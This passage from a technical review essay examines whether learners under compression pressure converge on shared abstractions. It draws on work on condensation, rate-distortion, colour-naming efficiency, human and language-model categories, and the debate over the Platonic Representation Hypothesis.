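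With more questions, condensation can describe more than a single natural latent can. A notebook may have the tags for some questions and not others, so a set of concepts can have several levels. In a collection of animal photographs, one latent might apply to all of them, another to the birds and another to the owls. A notebook can also have a single tag, for details that matter to only one question. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski calls the resulting property local relevance, meaning that typical questions can be answered from a small part of the stored information.

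Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same data nearly optimally, their latent variables will be approximately equivalent. If both condensations are perfect, each latent variable, together with all those that help describe the same observed variables and others besides, is equivalent to the corresponding set in the other person's condensation. If the condensations are only approximate, some of the information may be in neighbouring latent variables, so the matching sets have to be larger.

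A good condensation depends on being able to infer the latents from small pieces of data. Demski's review gives the bias of a coin as an example of a latent that applies to every toss. Using the bias as a latent gives a poor condensation if each question is about a single toss. Recording the bias to the nearest eighth takes 3 bits and the toss itself then takes another 0.73, so answering a question requires reading 3.73 bits, although the answer has only 1 bit of entropy. The theory would suit questions about batches of 1,000 tosses much better.

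Condensation also requires exact answers, so it has a rate but allows no distortion. Someone has to supply the list of questions, just as they must supply the observables for a natural latent and the target for an information bottleneck.

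## Whether different learners reach the same abstractions

Two learners under pressure to compress can still form different concepts, because the best lossy description depends on the distortion measure as well as the source. Suppose mushroom caps are red or brown and round or flat, with all four combinations equally common. One animal falls ill if it gets the colour wrong, and another if it gets the shape wrong. Each needs only one bit per mushroom, so their concepts are equally complex, where complexity in this section means the number of bits that a set of concepts keeps about the things it classifies. Each animal also has the rate-distortion curve of a fair coin, 1 − H(D). But one animal's bit records colour and the other's records shape, so the two bits share no information.

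### Random penalties

Marzen and DeDeo (2016), in *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs*, studied this effect in large environments. They imagined an organism that must recognise N states of its surroundings and incurs a penalty d(x,x̂) for mistaking state x for x̂, with no penalty for correct identification. They drew each of the other N(N−1) penalties at random from a single distribution, traced the rate-distortion curve with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and repeated the process with fresh penalties.

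In the simulations of Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, the rate-distortion curves of different environments became more alike as the number of states grew, and were nearly identical from 100 states upwards. An environment with 100 states has 9,900 penalties, and their overall statistics hardly vary from one draw to the next. Marzen and DeDeo could derive the convergence only for very low and very high distortion, and the evidence for the rest of the curve is numerical. The optimal codebooks, by contrast, "differ wildly" between environments. Marzen and DeDeo suggest that this is why many animals can fix the number of their sensory neurons early in development, while the wiring between them keeps adapting to experience.

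A rough calculation explains the difference. If the penalties follow an exponential distribution and the organism tolerates 1 per cent of the average penalty, any particular confusion has about a 1 per cent chance of being harmless. With 1,000 states, each state has about ten harmless substitutes in one environment and ten in another, but the two lists share only 0.1 members on average. The number of substitutes limits the rate, and Marzen and DeDeo show that 6.6 bits are enough at this tolerance, however many states there are. The concepts depend on which states are substitutes for each other, so they can differ between the two environments even when the rate is the same.

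The codebooks differ because the penalties are independent, but real penalties have more structure. For example, an animal that can safely confuse lions with tigers can probably confuse lions with leopards too. Still, the calculation shows that two learners with the same rate and the same distortion may divide up the world in unrelated ways.

### Summaries for a set of questions

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, builds this dependence on purpose into the definition of an abstraction. An abstraction is a small set of summary numbers, a, for answering a given set of queries about a system. Someone who knows only a should assume the distribution over states with the highest entropy that is compatible with it, m(a). The loss on a query Q is the divergence from the true distribution of answers to the distribution implied by m(a):

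loss = D(Q(p)‖Q(m(a))),

where p is the true distribution over states. Averaging over the queries, weighted by how often each one comes up, gives what programmers would call the leakiness of the abstraction.

How much information a summary loses depends on the question it is used to answer. For example, suppose a trick die shows only ones and sixes, equally often. Its average is 3.5, and the highest-entropy distribution with that average is a fair die. Both dice give a probability of 1/2 that the result is above three, so using only the average loses nothing for that question. But the true probability of a six is 1/2, while the fair die gives 1/6, a loss of 0.42 bits.

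Millidge nevertheless expects some abstractions to be useful for many queries. When many random contributions add up, their total often approaches one of a few standard distributions, regardless of the details. If the total is approximately normal, its mean and variance are enough to answer almost any question about it. Millidge calls this part of the paper speculative and supports it with intuition rather than proof.

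### What could restore agreement

Learners with different purposes could still reach the same abstractions if the source has structure that is useful for most of them. A natural latent is an extreme case, because every complete explanation of the dependence between two parts of a system must include it. Clusters are a more familiar example. Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, considers objects with two measured features, such as length and weight. The objects form four equally common round clusters with unit variance, centred at (7,13), (9,3), (14,3) and (14,10). With squared error as the distortion and a rate of 2 bits, the optimal code has four signals, one for each cluster, and the receiver decodes each signal as the cluster's centre. The centres act as prototypes, and the mean squared error per feature falls from about 15 with no signal to about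 1.

A learner who cared twice as much about weight as about length would still find the same four clusters, since they are far apart. But a learner who cared only about length would have no reason to separate the last two, which are both centred at a length of 14. Learners with moderately different purposes therefore still form the same concepts when the source has well-separated clusters, unless a learner's purpose ignores the features that separate them.

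Human learners seem to combine both influences. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, define the distortion of a concept as

α × (loss in predicting the label) + (1−α) × (squared error in the features).

At α = 1 this is the information bottleneck, which ignores how similar the objects look, and at α = 0 it ignores the labels. Imel and Zaslavsky compared the resulting optimal concepts with data from three classic experiments. In one, people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships that differed in tail, wings, nose and porthole. The best version of the model explained 93 per cent of the variance in the average responses, and all three versions fitted best when α was well away from 0 and 1. However, they chose α and β to fit the responses, so the result is evidence that people's categories are close to optimal for some plausible distortion measure,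 which was itself fitted to the same data.

Shared tasks are the other possible cause of agreement. Two learners who answer the same questions with the same frequencies have the same distortion measure, even if nothing in the source favours one division over another. The evidence from languages and neural networks usually involves both shared tasks and structured sources, so it is hard to tell which produced the agreement.

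### Colour names

Colour is the best-studied case. The World Color Survey asked native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name 330 colour chips. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these languages, and American English, with the bottleneck curve in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018). For each language, they calculated the proportion of speakers who used each word for each chip, which gives the noisy mapping p(t|x) from colours to words.

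The complexity of a naming system is the amount of information its words keep about the chip. If all the chips were equally common, identifying one exactly would take 8.4 bits. A language with three colour words can convey at most 1.6 bits, and one with eleven words at most 3.5. The model represents the colour in the speaker's mind as a blurred patch around the chip in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. Accuracy is how well the listener can recover this patch from the word. Two similar chips have overlapping patches, so giving them the same name loses little accuracy.

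The languages lay close to the curve, which is good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient for creatures with human colour vision. But the languages differ in how many bits they use, and a language with three colour words does not have the same concepts as one with eleven. Even at the same complexity, efficiency need not determine the categories. If all hues were equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the boundaries of four equal categories would change neither the complexity nor the accuracy. Only irregularities in perception, or in how often people need to talk about each colour, can favour particular boundaries.

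Several groups have since reproduced the efficiency result with artificial learners. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' vocabularies fell in about the same region of the accuracy–complexity plane as human languages when the messages were discrete. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* showed that very simple learners divided the colours near-optimally when rewarded for successful communication.

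Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated generations of networks that each learned words from the previous generation and also used them to communicate. The resulting systems were both efficient and similar to human ones, while learning alone or communication alone produced this result less clearly. How a vocabulary passes between learners may therefore matter as well as the trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

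These simulations are not fully independent evidence that any learner would arrive at human colour terms. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, for instance, the agents receive colours in CIELAB coordinates, with noise and colour frequencies taken from Zaslavsky and colleagues. Their distortion measure therefore includes a model of human perception from the start.

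Evidence on the categories themselves is more mixed. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Hadza people in Tanzania named 23 coloured tiles. The average speaker had a name for only about half of the tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Yet 74 per cent of the groups of tiles that a speaker called by the same name fell entirely within a single category common in the world's languages. Small groups are more likely to do this by chance, so the percentage alone exaggerates the agreement. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, argues that differences in saturation between the tiles could also explain the Hadza results.

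### Categories in people and language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the categories of people and language models across a much wider range of concepts. The human data came from three 1970s studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, in which people judged how well items fitted a category, such as how well a robin or a bat fitted the category "bird". Shani and colleagues took the vectors that represent these items in more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion weights, and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for clusters of nearby points.

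On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. The models were much worse at matching people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category. In most models, the similarity between an item's vector and the category's vector had a rank correlation below 0.2 with the human ratings.

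The agreement on categories shows that quite different networks recover much of the same grouping from the way people use words. The models did not necessarily discover these categories independently, because they learned from text by people who already had them, and k-means received the number of human categories as an input.

Shani and colleagues also claim that the models trade compression against meaning more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

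I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group),

with β = 1. The models' groupings scored lower, and so better, than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that people sacrifice statistical efficiency for richer and more flexible concepts.

The comparison favours the models by design, because the distances come from each model's own vectors and k-means tries to minimise the same distortion that the formula measures. Suppose a model's vectors place a robin, a sparrow, a bat and a mouse on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 9. The best two clusters group the bat with the birds and have an average squared distance of 0.5, compared with 6.25 for separating birds from mammals. For a given number of groups, no human division could have lower distortion than the best clusters in such a test, however efficient it was for the person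 using it. A fair comparison would need a distortion measure based on people's own judgements of similarity, or on a task that people and models share.

### Neighbours and distances

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that the representations of language and vision models became more similar as the models grew, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images.

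Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many measures compare all the items at once, and give high scores to unrelated networks if their vectors are long. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, averages about d/(n+d) for n unrelated pairs of random vectors of length d. With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for vectors of length 100 and 0.5 for vectors of length 1,000. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

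They correct for this by shuffling the items of one network, so that its vector for a cat might be paired with the other network's vector for a bridge. They repeat the entire comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers, for many shuffles. This gives a threshold c that unrelated networks rarely exceed. The corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if the score is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

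After this correction, the growing similarity in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. The neighbour measure finds each item's k closest items in both networks and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. For n items, chance agreement is k/(n−1), or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items, and does not depend on the length of the vectors. The distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

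You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures depend on them. To separate the two, they introduced a global measure that also ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of n−1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length, and computes the share of links that two networks have in common. In vision and language models, this share mostly rose with capacity even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and the pattern also appeared with video and text.

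They then gave each shared link, in the tree or between neighbours, a weight that falls as its lengths in the two networks diverge:

weight = exp(−|difference in log length|/τ).

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The rise with capacity flattened as τ fell, for both neighbours and the tree. The table gives the weight of a link at the three settings that You and colleagues call tolerant, moderate and strict.

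| Difference in length | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even the moderate setting ignores links whose lengths differ by 10 per cent, and the strict one requires agreement to about one part in ten thousand. Two networks could therefore have similar geometry and still fail these tests. The global measure also partly reflects local structure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and at least half of its links are of this kind. Agreement about nearest neighbours could account for a good part of the overlap.

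Together, these studies make it likely that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are most alike, but unlikely that their representations are converging in every respect. None of the studies measures how many bits the networks keep, so they cannot show whether compression causes the agreement.

### Which distinctions a language model must keep

A theorem about shared tasks gives a more exact answer for an idealised language model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses "task ecology" for the mix of contexts in which a model has to predict the next token. Let X be the state of the world, T the model's code for that state, C the context and Y the next token. The code may give several states the same value. The lowest log loss that any predictor can achieve with this code is

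H(Y|C,T) = H(Y|C,X) + I(X;Y|C,T).

No code can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the excess loss, which is the information about the next token that the code discards by merging states. It is zero exactly when all states that share a code value lead to the same predictions in every context that occurs in training.

The least complex code with no excess loss merges all the states that training never distinguishes, and only those. Its entropy, I*, is the least complexity at which the excess loss can reach zero. This code is the minimal sufficient statistic of the world state for answering the training contexts, and Dalla Riva acknowledges that the ingredients of the proof are standard. Two models with the same task mix, no excess loss and the least possible complexity must therefore divide the states in the same way. The theorem does not constrain the distances between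 their codes, so it gives no reason to expect the networks' geometry to match.

Suppose a shop is open or closed and its door is red or green, with all four states equally likely. If the training text depends only on whether the shop is open, then I* is 1 bit, and the best compact code omits the door's colour. If the text also depends on the colour in one context in a hundred, I* rises to 2 bits. A model that still omits the colour has an excess loss of only 0.01 bits per token.

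Dalla Riva also analyses a model that pays a price β for each bit of complexity. Splitting a group of states into two parts, with shares λ and 1−λ, is worthwhile if

average gain in predicting the next token > β H(λ),

where H(λ) is again the entropy of a biased coin. For the door, the gain is 0.01 bits and H(λ) is 1 bit, so the model should drop the colour if β is above 0.01. Rare or subtle distinctions are the first to go, even when they would matter a great deal to someone who later asks about them.

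The result implies that, in a model with fixed weights, no prompt can separate two states that produce the same output under every possible prompt. Adding new kinds of text to the training mix can create distinctions in the ideal code, but it cannot remove any as long as the old text stays in the mix.

Dalla Riva tested the last point with small transformers trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets. The test compared how well each model predicted intact code and code with its brackets shuffled. The difference in favour of intact code was −0.002 when all brackets were removed from the training text, 0.46 when 10 per cent of the bracketed code kept its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. No training example labelled code as valid or invalid. The experiment shows that a small network can learn a distinction once its training text reveals it, but Dalla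 Riva does not claim to model the largest systems.

The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, not the outcome of gradient descent, so real training may not meet its conditions. Whether training prefers simple codes strongly enough is an open question. A large text corpus also contains contexts that reveal an enormous number of distinctions, so I* is probably far more information than any model can hold. Below I*, agreement is no longer guaranteed, because two models may keep different parts of the useful information, as with a natural latent and a narrow channel.
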